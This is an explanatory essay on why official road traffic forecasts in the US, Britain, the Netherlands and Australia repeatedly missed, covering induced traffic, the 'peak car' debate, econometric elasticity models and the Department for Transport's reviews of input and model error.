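In the United States, state and regional agencies send 20-year traffic forecasts to the Federal Highway Administration, and the federal transport department adds them up in a regular report to Congress. The State Smart Transportation Initiative, a group that advises state transport departments, checked every such forecast since 1999. According to Streetsblog USA's *Transpo Agencies Are Terrible at Predicting Traffic Levels*, the forecasts were too high in every year that could be compared with actual driving. The group's Eric Sundquist complained that agencies behaved "as if they expect the year to be 1980 forever". The 1999 report overestimated traffic in 2012 by 22%. A later report used data from 2008 and predicted 3.3 trillion vehicle miles for 2012, which was 11% too high after only four years.

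Streetsblog USA's *The Feds Quietly Acknowledge the Driving Boom Is Over* gives the group's count as 61 consecutive forecasts that were too high. Many of them were too high for the same period of flat American traffic, so they are not 61 separate mistakes, but they show that nobody revised the methods in time.

McCahill, in *U.S. DOT*, quotes the federal department's 2015 report to Congress, which found that states had tended to underpredict traffic when it was growing rapidly and to overpredict it when growth was slowing or traffic was falling. The report attributed this to many states waiting to see whether new data mark a one-time event or the start of a trend.

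Waiting for past averages to reflect a change in growth can make forecasts too high or too low. Suppose a forecaster projects the average growth of the past ten years, and growth drops from 4% a year to 1% and stays there. Five years later, the average is still 2.5%. A 20-year forecast made then ends up 34% too high, even though half the data come from after the change. If growth had instead risen from 1% to 4%, the average would also be 2.5%, but the forecast would end up 25% too low. Real forecasters use more complicated methods, but the British forecasts of 1985 were also too low, and those of 1989 too high.

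The two Streetsblog articles suggest another cause: states have a reason to forecast high, because they supply the figures and want federal money for highways, and agencies use the forecasts to justify new roads. That alone can't explain why states' forecasts were too low during rapid growth, but it may have made the overprediction larger. Tony Dutzik of the Frontier Group, a research organisation that has often criticised highway spending, pointed out to McCahill that the states' forecasts remained well above the federal one after the correction.

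The corrections were large. Early in 2014 the federal report to Congress forecast growth of 1.36% to 1.85% a year, although traffic had not grown by even 1% in any year since 2004. A few months later the Federal Highway Administration published its own forecast of 0.75% a year for the next thirty years, about the same as its forecast for population growth. The 2015 report lowered the states' forecast of 1.41% to 1.04%. Over twenty years, growth of 1.85% a year adds 44% to traffic, while growth of 0.75% adds 16%. Traffic then grew by 2.3% in 2015, when the economy was strong and petrol was cheap. One year is weak evidence, but a forecast lowered after a long flat period can also turn out wrong.

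### The Dutch record

In 2017 the Dutch government published high and low projections of car traffic, starting from 2014. Bleijenberg's *Are we seeing the end of growth in car traffic?* reports that car traffic in 2019 was more than 3% below the low projection for that year, so the gap opened within five years and before the pandemic. In its next projections, the government cut the upper figure for growth by 2040 from 27% to 13%. The new low projection has car traffic per inhabitant falling by 11% between 2018 and 2040.

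Bleijenberg was president of Transport & Environment, a campaign group that opposes new motorways, and had a rival forecast to defend. He checked each forecast by calculating the driving time it implied. The upper projection required the average inhabitant to spend 32% more time driving in 2050 than in 2018, but according to Dutch statistics, driving time had fallen by 1% a year between 2010 and 2017. His own forecast assumed that people spend a roughly constant amount of time travelling each day, about 70 minutes, and he judged that it had been fairly accurate between 2010 and 2019. The check is useful even to someone who doubts that travel time is constant, because it converts a growth rate into a change in daily driving time, which can be compared with survey data.

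By the time the government lowered its projections, it had already decided to expand the motorways on the strength of the old ones.

### Forecasts as a reason to build

The British department's approach to roads was to forecast the traffic and then build enough road to carry it. The department called this demand-led, and its critics called it "predict and provide". A higher forecast strengthens the case for a road because it raises both the number of drivers expected to save time and the congestion they would be expected to face without the road. Since speeds fall faster as a road fills up, an error in the forecast can change the estimated benefit by a larger percentage than it changes the estimated traffic.

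Industry groups made the same case with cruder figures. Penman reported in *The Independent* that the British Roads Federation, which lobbied for more roads, claimed traffic had grown by 2.5% for every 1% of economic growth between 1963 and 1993. This implied that any government that wanted growth would have to plan for the traffic. The ratio was already out of date. According to the department's later table, the economy grew by 2.1% a year in the 1990s and traffic by 1.4%. From 2000 to 2007 the economy grew by 2.8% a year, and traffic again grew by 1.4% a year, compared with the 7% implied by the federation's ratio.

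Melia describes how ministers cancelled a few controversial schemes from the 1989 programme in 1993, as protesters occupied construction sites, then cut the programme back in the November 1994 budget and cancelled most of the rest in 1996. Based on interviews with former ministers, officials and campaigners, he attributes the cuts to public opinion, which the protests had influenced, and to a rational response to changing transport circumstances. After 1997 Labour spent little on new roads. The coalition government that followed announced a large increase in spending in June 2013, with the budget for main roads planned to almost triple between 2015 and 2021. Melia attributes this reversal partly to the recession of 2007–9, which had changed prevailing ideas about the economy.

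New traffic forecasts came out a month after the announcement. Campaign for Better Transport (2013), a pressure group for public transport, objected that the department's forecasts had been too high for more than twenty years, and that traffic in 2012 was lower than in 2003. The group's director, Stephen Joseph, called it madness to base a £28 billion policy on "such shaky forecasting" (Campaign for Better Transport). Carbon Brief's *Government plans to increase road traffic by 40 per cent* described the central forecast of 42% growth by 2040 as an obstacle to climate targets. The Road Investment Strategy of December 2014 gave three scenarios for the main roads, and in the lowest, traffic grew by 27%.

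In *What follows if the new traffic forecasts are valid?* (2013), Goodwin set aside whether the forecasts were right, since they would be influential either way, and asked what followed if people believed them. He concluded, as quoted by ORourke, that congestion would get worse and traffic slower even if the government delivered every road improvement under discussion. Prescott had made the same point against the 1989 programme. A high forecast is therefore as good a reason to restrain traffic, by charging for road use or improving the alternatives, as it is to build roads. The choice between them depends on how new roads affect traffic.

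### Induced traffic

In 1990 Atkins told the Commons, on the government's behalf, that traffic demand depended mainly on economic growth. He said road improvements might move traffic to better roads but would not measurably affect its overall level. In 1994 the government's advisers, the Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment, published a report on induced traffic, the extra traffic that a new or wider road creates. Melia notes that the idea went back at least to 1962. The committee added stronger evidence, which it presented in technical language with cautious recommendations.

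By 1999 ministers had reversed their position. Glenda Jackson, a transport minister, said in Hansard's *Road Traffic* (1999) that adding capacity in congested conditions generates more traffic, and called this a fundamental flaw of predict and provide. The department had not estimated how many new roads would be needed to keep traffic moving at the same speed.

The mechanism is the National Transport Model's feedback working in reverse. In the earlier example, congestion had cut the car's advantage over the train to 10 minutes. Widening the road removes the 8-minute delay and restores the advantage to 18 minutes, so some rail passengers start to drive. Other people choose a more distant shop or job because they can now reach it in the time a nearer one used to take. The model can represent both responses, but it fixes the number of trips with little regard to the time and money they take.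 It therefore leaves out most of the extra trips people might make because travel is easier.

Induced traffic can make a bad forecast look accurate. Suppose a road carries 80,000 vehicles a day and can take 90,000. Forecasters predict 100,000, so the government widens it. Without the widening, traffic would have grown to only 85,000, which the old road could have carried. The widening attracts another 10,000 vehicles, which brings the total to 95,000. The forecast then appears to be 5% too high instead of 18%, and the widening appears to have been needed because traffic exceeds the old road's capacity.

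Much of the building planned in 1989 never happened. If new roads create traffic, the cancellations reduced traffic below what it would otherwise have been, and government policy caused some of the error in the 1989 forecast. The department could not have used this defence at the time, because it maintained that roads made no measurable difference to demand. It is also unclear how much of the error the cancellations would explain. The length of the motorway network grew by 13% in the 1990s and by 3% in the 2000s, while traffic grew by 14% and 6%. Induced traffic would explain why both slowed together, but recession and tight public spending could also explain it.

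Researchers still disagree about how much traffic new roads induce. Melia reports that the Highways Agency, which ran England's main roads, published modest estimates in 2013 for roads it had built, but that Sloman and colleagues found much more induced traffic when they reanalysed some of the same data in 2017. He adds that nobody has established a relationship between road capacity, traffic and congestion that holds everywhere. Forecasters therefore have to judge induced traffic road by road, and a national forecast can only include a rough average.

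## 2010 to 2018: the dispute over why car traffic stopped growing

By 2013 road traffic in Great Britain was only 0.4% above its 2003 level, according to the Department for Transport's *Understanding the drivers of road travel* (2015). Because the population had grown, the average person was driving less, about 12% fewer miles than in the mid-1990s. Other rich countries had similar figures, and the transport researchers Millard-Ball and Schipper described the slowdown in eight of them. The debate became known as "peak car", after "peak oil". Most people accepted the measurements but disagreed about what would happen next.

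In 2012 Goodwin sorted the explanations into three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Why car use stopped growing | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted growth | Incomes stagnated and fuel became dearer | Traffic grows for several more decades, at a slowing rate |
| A ceiling reached | More driving no longer repays the time and money | Car use per person stays level and total traffic is fairly stable |
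| Peak car | Policy, technology and attitudes changed, as well as prices | Car use per person falls for a long time |

The transport department believed that growth had only been interrupted. Its 2015 report concluded that growth would resume, because it expected national income per person to rise by 66% by 2040 while better engines cut the fuel cost of driving by 22%. The transport researcher David Metz made the best-known recent case for a ceiling. Goodwin leaned towards a peak, and argued in *Peak Car* (2010), a series of articles, that there was evidence car travel had peaked and not just levelled off.

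In May 2014 the New Zealand transport ministry brought Goodwin and Metz together in London with the department's chief economist and Stephen Glaister, who ran the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity. In their report on the meeting, Lyons and Goodwin wrote that there was no professional consensus behind the official forecasts or any alternative.

The dispute was hard to settle partly because, as Goodwin noted, all three hypotheses fitted the traffic of 2012. Over the next five to ten years, a ceiling and a peak would look much alike, and only interrupted growth would look different. Over 15 to 40 years, interrupted growth would flatten too, at a higher level, and traffic would be falling only under peak car. A planner could therefore learn within a decade whether growth had resumed, but would have to wait much longer to learn whether car use was level or falling.

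### Why there might be a ceiling

Tanner's ceiling in the 1960s was on the number of cars, while later arguments for a ceiling mostly concern travel time. Bleijenberg based his Dutch forecast on the idea, dating from the 1970s, that people spend a roughly constant time travelling each day. Zahavi built this "travel time budget" into a forecasting model in 1974. If the time is fixed, people can travel further only by travelling faster, which they did for decades by moving from walking and buses to cars. Once most people who want a car have one, and the roads get no faster, distance stops growing.

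Average daily travel time is not quite constant, however. Goodwin noticed that the figure given was 55 minutes in early discussions, 60 in later ones and 1.1 hours (66 minutes) in recent ones. At an unchanged speed, this 20% increase in time would increase distance by the same proportion, about as much as British traffic grew between 1990 and 2010. The average also hides very large differences between people, so it does not show that any individual has a fixed travel time budget.

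Metz explained the ceiling by geometry. If shops are evenly spread, the number within reach grows with the square of the distance, so travelling two miles instead of one gives a person four times the choice. But each extra shop is worth less to the shopper than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that every fourfold increase in choice is worth the same. Starting from one mile, the first increase takes one extra mile, the next two and the third four, so the benefit per extra mile halves each time. Eventually, travelling farther isn't worth the time, even to someone who can easily afford the petrol. Metz therefore expected income to have less and less effect on how far people travel.

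Schafer and Victor (2000) started from the same stable travel time but drew a different conclusion, as Goodwin recounts. They expected the total distance people travel, by all means of transport, to keep rising strongly with income. Since people have no more hours to spend travelling, they switch to faster transport as they get richer, and eventually replace some driving with flying. The forecast had air travel making up 36% of world travel by 2050 and car use per person in North America peaking by about 2010. Schafer and Victor apparently made the calculations around 1996, when hardly anyone expected a peak, which gives the forecast more weight than explanations devised afterwards.

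A shift to flying would probably make car travel level off and then decline gently. A person whose only travel is an hour of driving a day at 30 miles an hour covers 30 miles. They could cover 60 miles in the same time by spending an average of about five of those minutes in a plane at 400 miles an hour, which would cut their car travel by only 8%.

Metz expected the link between income and travel to fade, while Schafer and Victor's argument depended on it staying strong. Figures for car traffic cannot settle the dispute, because both arguments imply that extra income eventually stops adding to car use. Total distance travelled, including flights, would settle it, but Goodwin reported unresolved doubts about how to count international air travel. Both arguments could also be right about different journeys, since Metz was writing about daily travel. People may have all the supermarkets they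 want within reach and still want more holidays abroad.

Gargett, writing for the Australian government's transport research bureau, estimated a separate ceiling on traffic per person for each of some 25 countries, allowing for fuel prices and the state of each economy. About 20 of the countries had broadly similar ceilings, with a cluster between 8,000 and 12,000 vehicle kilometres per person a year, or roughly 5,000 to 7,500 miles. The United States was far above the rest, and Canada came between Sweden and Germany. This is evidence against the idea that every country will end up driving as much as Americans do. It is weaker evidence that a ceiling exists, because Gargett's curve always has one. The curve also cannot turn downwards, so the model could not have detected a peak. When car use fell, the model fitted the fall through the other variables or a slightly lower ceiling.

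Some people at the London meeting suggested a different reason for the levelling off. Britain had built few major roads for about 20 years, and car use might have settled at the level that the existing roads, prices and public transport could support. The distinction matters to road planners because widening a motorway would raise that level but not a true ceiling.

### Opposite movements behind the flat total

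The department's 2015 report broke the British total down by type of person, road and vehicle.

| Group | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Men, miles driven per person | 2002–2013 | −17% |
| Women, miles driven per person | 2002–2013 | −2% |
| People aged 70 and over, miles driven per person | 2002–2013 | +42% |
| Motorway traffic | 1993–2013 | +47% |
| Traffic on main urban roads | 1993–2013 | 0% |
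| Car traffic | 2000–2013 | +2% |
| Van traffic | 2000–2013 | +30% |
| Lorry traffic | 2000–2013 | −12% |

Hardly any of these groups showed the flat trend of the total. Goodwin pointed out that driving rose among the old because a generation that had driven all its life was replacing one that had driven less, not because old people were taking up driving. Growth of this kind ends once every generation has grown up with cars, which fits the idea of a ceiling.

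In his 2010 articles, Goodwin had suggested breaking the figures down to tell whether car use was approaching a ceiling or had peaked, because a total that is levelling off looks the same as one that is about to fall. Near a ceiling, one would expect the heaviest users to level off while the others caught up, whereas after a peak some of the leading groups would already be driving less. In Britain young men, the richest men and Londoners were all driving less, which by this test favoured peak car. But prices, jobs or taxes might also explain each of these declines.

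The share of young adults with driving licences fell in many countries after the 1990s, especially among men. In Britain the fall began in the mid-1990s, while the economy was growing, so the 2008 recession cannot have started it. Many young people said they were only putting off learning to drive, but Stokes followed successive generations through the National Travel Survey and found that fewer of them got licences than had planned to. Those who learned late also seemed to drive less.

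Money was part of the reason. The employment rate of the youngest adults fell by 10.5 percentage points between 2001 and 2011, starting well before the recession. In 2014 the average cost of car insurance was £1,100 for drivers aged 17 to 22 and £290 for those in their sixties. In surveys from 2009 to 2013, about half of 17- to 20-year-olds without a licence gave some kind of cost as their main reason.

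The evidence for a change in taste is weaker. The Department for Transport cited research in which young people regarded owning a car as a sign of success and enjoyed driving more than older people did. Its second review of the evidence, *Latest evidence on factors impacting road traffic growth* (2018), reports that only 1.3% of young people mentioned the environment as a reason for not getting a licence. The internet did not clearly replace travel either. In Scottish survey data, people who spent more time online also travelled more, up to about 20 hours online a week, and travel declined beyond that. Hallett and Stokes had wondered in 1990 whether some portable computer might one day take over the car's psychological appeal, but they thought it so unlikely that they left it out of their later work. In 2012 Goodwin knew of no government transport agency that was funding research on how smartphones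 affected travel.

The richest fifth of British men had cut their driving most, even though their incomes had risen. This conflicts with the interrupted growth hypothesis, which implies that in hard times the poor drive less while the rich keep driving as much as before. Goodwin thought it was consistent with wealthy people finding it easier to live without a car.

A more mundane explanation is the decline of company cars. British employers used to provide cars as an untaxed perk, and later taxes even rewarded high mileage. Governments then tightened the rules in stages, notably in 1993–4 and 2002–3. *On the Move* (Le Vine and Jones, 2012), whose figures the department used, found that company car mileage fell by 37% between 1995–7 and 2005–7, while private car ownership per person rose by 17%. Company car ownership fell most steeply among people with the highest incomes, while the link between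 income and private car ownership was much more stable. The decline of company cars accounted for most of the fall in driving among men between 30 and 60, though not among those under 30. Outside London, people over 30, who made up 70% of the driving-age population, would have gone on driving more each year if company car use had not fallen.

This was awkward for both sides. The department reasoned that company car mileage could not fall indefinitely, so the decline would eventually stop holding traffic down. That supports the view that growth was only interrupted. But the cause was a tax reform, not a recession or a rise in fuel prices, and it had lowered traffic for years while the economy grew.

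London's traffic fell from 2000 onwards while its population and wealth increased. Traffic in England's other large conurbations fell far less, at about the national rate, and the loss of company cars explains a good deal of the difference. Still, some evidence from cities suggests that policy can reduce car use. Goodwin cites studies by Hass-Klau in which new tram lines in European cities reduced car ownership nearby by an average of 13%, even though those districts became richer. In three English towns where councils promoted other ways of travelling, the number of trips people made as car drivers fell by 9% between 2004 and 2008, compared with 1.2% in towns of similar size. British rail travel also grew strongly as car use fell, which makes it hard to argue that Britons had simply had enough of travelling.

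### The case for income and fuel prices

Writers on peak car relied heavily on the fact that car use per person had levelled off in the early 2000s, several years before oil prices peaked and the recession began in 2008. Bastian, Börjesson and Eliasson (2015), in *Explaining "peak car" with economic variables*, answered that fuel prices had started to rise much earlier. In the United States the real price of petrol doubled in the six years to 2008. An influential early study had called a 35% rise between 2000 and 2005 "relatively stable".

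They then tested the simplest economic model they could build:

ln(traffic per person) = b0 + b1 ln(fuel price) + b2 ln(national income per person) + error.

Because the variables are in logarithms, b1 and b2 are elasticities. Bastian and colleagues estimated them separately for six countries, mostly with yearly data from 1980 to 2013 or later. They deliberately left out other variables to test whether income and fuel prices alone could reproduce the plateau. If they could, changing lifestyles would not be needed to explain the total. Otherwise, something else must have caused the plateau, and changing lifestyles would be a candidate.

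In the United States, the estimated elasticities of driving per person were −0.14 for fuel price and 0.71 for income. Doubling the fuel price therefore cuts driving per person by 9%, and income per person has to rise by about 15% to make up for it. A few years of rising fuel prices and ordinary economic growth are enough to keep driving per person flat. The model matched the American plateau closely and the French and British ones fairly closely. It also reproduced the upturn in 2014.

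Bastian and colleagues made three further arguments. First, the slowdown came at about the same time in countries with very different cities, cultures and populations, which suggests a common cause such as the price of oil. Second, when fuel prices fell in 2014 and 2015, driving per person rose in all four countries with recent data. Third, the elasticities were in line with estimates made long before the plateau, so a forecaster in the 1990s who knew future incomes and fuel prices could have predicted it. The first argument is the weakest, because mobile internet access also reached all the countries at about the same time.

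The fit was worse than it first appears. The paper's main error measure divides by the number of years outside the square root instead of inside it, which makes the errors look smaller than the usual measure would, so the plain average error is a safer guide. By that measure, the British model was 3.2% too low in 1991–2002 and 1.9% too high in 2003–2014. These errors are small, but they change sign at the period in dispute, as they would if something besides income and fuel prices had slowed traffic. For Britain after 1995, Bastian and colleagues also counted only private cars, so that changes in company car tax would not distort the results. This was sensible, but it means they explained British car use after removing one of the main things that had depressed it.

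The model failed to reproduce the continued fall in Australian driving after 2008, and in Germany the effect of fuel prices was not statistically significant. Bastian and colleagues suspected problems with the traffic data in both countries. They also found that the influence of income had been declining for decades in every country. Bastian and Börjesson (2014) had already found signs of a ceiling on driving among high-income city dwellers in Sweden, although economic variables explained total driving in Sweden.

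Stapleton, Sorrell and Schwanen (2017), in *Peak car and increasing rebound*, did a similar analysis for Great Britain from 1970 to 2012, adding several other variables. They attributed the recent decline to higher fuel prices, the financial crisis and the growth of cities, and found no evidence that information technology or rising income inequality had contributed. They estimated elasticities of 0.55 for income and −0.26 for the fuel cost of driving. If these held, and national income and fuel costs changed as the department expected, car travel per person would be about 41% higher by 2040, before any effect of city growth. The economic explanation of the plateau therefore gave reason to expect strong growth after it, provided that the economy grew as officials assumed.

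Their result for cities is harder to accept. A 1% rise in the share of the population living in the five largest cities went with a 1.7% fall in distance driven. If that share were 20%, a 1% rise would take it to 20.2%, meaning that one person in 500 had moved to a big city. Even if those people had been average motorists and all of them gave up driving, national car travel would fall by only 0.2%. The variable must be a proxy for other changes that happened as cities grew, as Stapleton and colleagues suspected. Possible changes include better public transport, scarcer parking and younger populations, which Goodwin had listed among the causes of peak car.

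### A test that leaves out the plateau

Wadud and Baierl (2017) objected, in a published comment titled *Explaining 'peak car' with economic variables*, that Bastian and colleagues had estimated their elasticities from data that included the plateau. The model had therefore already been fitted to the plateau it was supposed to predict. Wadud and Baierl refitted it to data from 1980 to 2003 only, then fed in the actual incomes and fuel prices of the following years. The table gives the average error from 2003 to the end of the data, with a positive figure for a prediction that was too high.

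| Country | Fitted to all years | Fitted to 1980–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.2% | +3.0% |
| France | +1.0% | +6.3% |
| United Kingdom | +1.8% | +6.9% |

When fitted to the earlier years, the model missed the plateau in France and Britain. Yet the elasticities had barely changed. For Britain, the income elasticity was 1.16 instead of 1.07, and the fuel price elasticity was −0.32 instead of −0.37. Bastian and colleagues had cited the similarity of the British estimates for the two periods as a sign that the relationship was stable.

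Small differences in elasticity matter a great deal when income and fuel prices move far from their past averages. Suppose both are 40% above the level at which the two versions of the British model agree. The version fitted to the earlier years then predicts almost 5% more traffic than the other. That is about the same as the gap between the two British errors in the table, and as several years' growth in car use. So one side could call the elasticities stable while the other, looking at the same pair, found that they failed.

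Wadud and Baierl also ran the model on all the years with an extra term for the period after 2003. They estimated that car use per person in that period was about 5% lower in France and 7% lower in Britain than income and fuel prices would imply. In the United States the term was close to zero. They concluded that peak car might have happened in Britain and France but not in America. They also noted that a straight-line trend alone explained 91% to 98% of the variation in the three countries, so the high statistical fit of either model is weak evidence for it. Two quantities that both drift upwards for decades can also appear to be related when they are not, and neither paper fully ruled this out.

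Official reviewers gave more weight to the economic evidence. In 2014 Charlene Rohr and James Fox of RAND Europe, a research institute, reviewed the literature for the Department for Transport. They found that many studies mentioned income and fuel prices, but none measured how much of the slowdown these explained. Both also worked on the department's 2018 update, by which time they could cite Bastian and colleagues, Stapleton and colleagues, and a French study. Based on these three studies, they concluded that income and fuel costs still had a strong influence and that it was premature to call other factors more important. They found little evidence of a ceiling, except perhaps among the richest. Their discussion of income and fuel prices did not mention Wadud and Baierl's objection to one of the three studies. They did warn that nobody had yet examined age, sex, place, car ownership and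 immigration together, and that studying them separately could exaggerate the effect of each.

### How the three hypotheses fared

Traffic did start growing again. American traffic grew by 0.4% in 2013 and 1.7% in 2014, according to an article from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. Americans drove 40 billion more miles in the first half of 2015 than in the same months of 2007, the previous record, according to an opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal (2015). British traffic in the third quarter of 2014 was 2.2% higher than a year earlier, and by 2025 it was about 13% above its 2013 level.

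This is evidence against any version of peak car in which total traffic falls. In 2012 Goodwin sketched a scenario in which English traffic declined by about 0.5% a year, though he offered it as a way to test road schemes, not as a forecast. The department was right that growth would resume, and its 2015 remark that growth might continue at the pre-recession rate of about 1% a year was close to what followed.

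The result is different for car use per person, the subject of the dispute. British car traffic rose by only 8% between 2010 and 2025. If the population grew by about 0.8% a year, as England's had since 2005, it grew by about 13% over those fifteen years, and the average person drove slightly less at the end than at the start. The pandemic makes the last few years hard to interpret, but car use per person seems to have levelled off or slowly declined, rather than paused before growing again. More people and more vans produced much of the growth in total traffic.

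Goodwin doubted in 2012 that anyone could rule out any of the three hypotheses within two or three years. Some of the work that later narrowed them down needed no new data. Forecasters could have used the travel survey to separate population growth from driving per person, and company cars from private ones. They could also have fitted a model to the years before 2003 and fed in the incomes and fuel prices that followed, as Wadud and Baierl did five years later. This would have shown that income and fuel prices explained much of the British slowdown, but probably not all of it. But the best test of the economic explanation was the fall in fuel prices, which did not come until 2014.

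No survey in 2012 could show whether a man who had not learned to drive at 20 would be driving at 40. According to the 2018 review, Chatterjee and colleagues found that young people's car use was rising more slowly with age than in earlier generations, and expected the difference to last throughout their lives.

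## 2015 to 2022: official reviews ask whether the model or its inputs were at fault

In 2018 the Department for Transport gave two possible reasons why its last four forecasts differed from actual traffic. The relationship between travel and the factors that influence it might have changed (model error), or the forecasts of income, population and fuel prices might have been wrong (input error). The department could respond to input error by keeping its model and looking for better economic forecasts, but a faulty model would mispredict traffic even if those forecasts were exactly right.

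### Splitting a forecast error

To separate input error from model error, a forecaster waits until the forecast year has passed and reruns the old model with the actual inputs. The published forecast minus the rerun is the input error, and the rerun minus the actual traffic is the model error.

Take an invented model with an income elasticity of 0.8 and a fuel price elasticity of −0.3, both within the ranges that Dunkerley and colleagues reported. With traffic at 100 in the base year,

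traffic = 100 × (income / base income)^0.8 × (fuel price / base fuel price)^(−0.3).

The forecasters expect income to grow by 25% over ten years and fuel prices to stay the same. In fact, income grows by 15%, fuel prices rise by 10% and traffic reaches 104.

| | Income | Fuel price | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | +25% | 0% | 119.5 |
| Rerun with actual drivers | +15% | +10% | 108.7 |
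| Outturn | +15% | +10% | 104 |

The forecast of 119.5 was 14.9% above the actual figure of 104. Input error accounts for 10.4 percentage points of that and model error for the other 4.5. Correcting income alone would have lowered the forecast to 111.8, so the income forecast caused most of the input error.

Whether the model or its inputs were at fault depends on what counts as part of the model. If the number of trips comes from a separate model, a mistake in that number is an input error for the main model but a model error for the system as a whole.

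The National Transport Model is also less regular than this formula, because its elasticities shrink over time. *National Transport Model Version 2R Peer Review* (Bates, Williams and Stoneman, 2020), which the department commissioned, gives a fuel price elasticity of −0.32 for 2015, −0.19 for 2030 and −0.15 for 2050. Part of the drop arises because the 2015 figure leaves out the feedback from congestion. The rest comes from rising incomes. The model puts a higher value on richer people's time, so money becomes a smaller part of the cost of a journey. An error in the fuel price therefore distorts a forecast for 2050 less than one for 2030.

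### How much the inputs explain

The Department for Transport reported that its model came within 1% of total traffic in 2010 when run with the actual values of its inputs. The forecast published in 2008 had been about 3% too high for that year, which suggests that inaccurate inputs caused at least two-thirds of the error.

The rerun was a short and fairly easy test. English traffic was only about 1% higher in 2010 than in 2003, the model's base year, so a forecaster who assumed no growth would have done about as well. The rerun does show that the model could forecast flat traffic when given a recession and expensive fuel. It has no bearing on the 1989 forecasts, which the department made before this model existed.

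The Department for Transport's *National Road Traffic Projections 2022* (2022) acknowledges a finding that the department's inputs had contributed to past overprediction. It adds that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster, had since cut its forecasts of long-term growth, and that the statistics office had lowered its population projections. Compared with the 2018 inputs, projected economic growth between 2025 and 2050 was 6% lower and the projected population in 2050 was 5% smaller. Yet the traffic forecast for 2050 fell by only 1%, because lower running costs for electric cars, an upward rebasing of the traffic statistics and extra van and lorry traffic after the pandemic nearly offset the cuts.

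The Department for Transport expected slower economic growth to reduce traffic by slowing the rise in the value of time. A test in its *National Transport Model* (2020) suggests that this effect is tiny. When the department made the value of time grow five times as fast relative to income as it normally assumed, traffic in 2050 rose by 0.4%. Wrong income forecasts probably distort traffic forecasts more through car ownership and van traffic, which the model also links to income.

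A rough calculation suggests how much of the longer miss came from wrong inputs. In 2008 the department forecast 32% more traffic in England between 2003 and 2025, assuming that the economy would grow by 2.5% a year and the population by 14.5% over the period. If traffic grows in proportion to population and income per person explains the rest, the forecast implies an income elasticity of about 0.35. The economy actually grew by roughly 1.4% a year and the population by 0.8% a year, or about 19% in total. With these figures the same formula gives 25% more traffic, but the actual increase was 13%. Wrong inputs would then account for about 6 points of the 17% forecast error, and model error, including the effect of the pandemic, for the other 10 or so.

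The calculation ignores fuel prices and congestion, so it is only an indication. But its result agrees with that of Wadud and Baierl's model, which overpredicted British car use by about 7% even with the actual incomes and fuel prices. The 2008 population forecast also appears to have been too low. If so, a correct one would have made the traffic forecast worse.

BITRE's *Forecasting Australian Transport* (2018) reviews the forecasts that the Australian government's transport research bureau has made since the 1960s. The bureau's first traffic forecast, from 1966, was almost exactly right for the next 25 years because it set the ceiling on driving per person too low and the population too high, and the two errors cancelled. Its 1995 forecast of total city travel was accurate because it missed both a coming fall in travel per person and a rise in immigration, which offset each other. Its 2005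 forecast allowed for some of the extra immigration but still overestimated travel per person, so it was too high.

The bureau also made clear modelling errors. Four of its five traffic forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s extrapolated total traffic as exponential growth, although driving per person was already levelling off.

### Trips per person

The British forecasts went most clearly wrong on the trip rate, the average number of trips a person makes in a year. Bates and colleagues report from the National Travel Survey that it peaked at 1,097 in 1996–98 and fell 15% to 934 in 2015. By 2018 it had risen to 986.

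A separate model estimates the number of trips for the National Transport Model. The version the department released in 2011 still used a method based on surveys from 1988 to 1996. Keeping the trip rate at 1,097 would have overestimated trips by 17% by 2015. It would have overestimated traffic by less, because the biggest reductions were in the shortest trips, mainly walks and cycle rides.

Trip rates fell by an average of less than 1% a year. The Department for Transport explains that the survey's sample was small, so such a trend had to last many years before it would affect the trip model. The department reconsidered its trip rates in 2014, found that they had been falling since 1998, and extended the decline in a straight line from 2010 to 2016. This projection was accurate until 2015, when trip rates began to rise. The department had just made 2015 the new base year for its main model.

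The correction may also have been too large. For 2015, the new trip model gave 23% fewer trips than the old one had forecast, while the survey showed that trips had fallen only 15% from their peak. Bates and colleagues asked for a fuller explanation of the difference.

### Running the model backwards

After rebuilding the model on 2015 data, the department tested it by running it backwards to 2003. The department had good traffic data for 2003 because that was the old model's base year. It entered the fuel costs, fares, incomes and road lengths of 2003, and the model calculated where people went, how they travelled and which roads they used.

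The model took the number of trips people made as an input, so the department tried six estimates of it, keeping the other inputs the same. With the old model's trip numbers, modelled car traffic in 2003 was nearly 16% too high. An estimate that assumed trip rates had already reached their 2015 level by 2003 gave far too little traffic, and the closest estimate gave only 0.1% too little. The department preferred an estimate that left car traffic 3.7% too low because it relied on recorded trip rates and population, while the closest one relied partly on an extrapolated trend.

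That was a careful choice, but the procedure weakens the test. The department would try another number of trips whenever the traffic did not match. Someone forecasting 2015 traffic in 2003 could not have done this.

Run backwards from 2015, the model put car travel in 2003 at 323 billion kilometres, but the actual figure was 335 billion. Because its figure for 2003 was too low, the model overpredicted growth to 2015, by almost 4% of 2003 traffic. That excess was larger than the growth in British car traffic between 2000 and 2013, which was only about 2%.

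The errors were also much larger for some areas and types of trip than for the total. Modelled car travel was close to the actual figure in rural areas and smaller towns, but 7% too low in the large conurbations and 21% too low in London. Commuting and business trips were within 5%, while leisure and other discretionary travel was 15.6% too low. The department explains the London error by saying that the 2015 data reflect a recent habit of leaving the car at home, which the model also applied to 2003. The inputs also left out some of the road space that London had taken away from cars.

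The errors were larger still for the number of trips by each means of travel.

| | Old model, 2003 (million trips a day) | Backwards test, 2003 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 27.4 | 16.2 | −41% |
| Cycling | 1.6 | 1.4 | −17% |
| Car drivers | 38.7 | 34.7 | −10% |
| Car passengers | 20.0 | 19.5 | −2% |
| Bus | 6.5 | 8.4 | +29% |
| Rail | 2.0 | 3.5 | +76% |
| All trips | 96.2 | 83.7 | −13% |

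The first column comes from the old model, which used outdated trip rates, and not from a count, so the 13% shortfall may be the old model's error as much as the new one's. The rail figure is harder to excuse, because many people switched to trains between 2003 and 2015 and the new model, which started from their behaviour in 2015, reversed too little of that change.

The published error for distance travelled by car drivers was only −3.7% because two larger errors partly cancelled. The model had 10.3% too few car trips, but its average car trip was about 7% too long (0.897 × 1.073 = 0.963). If it had had the right number of trips and the same error in length, car travel would have been about 7% too high. The shortfall in trips also averaged over errors in both directions, with 26% too few car trips for recreation and 25% too many for holidays.

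Errors that cancel out over one period may add up over another. The trip rate fell in most years between 2003 and 2015 and then rose, so the two errors in the test probably did not keep cancelling out.

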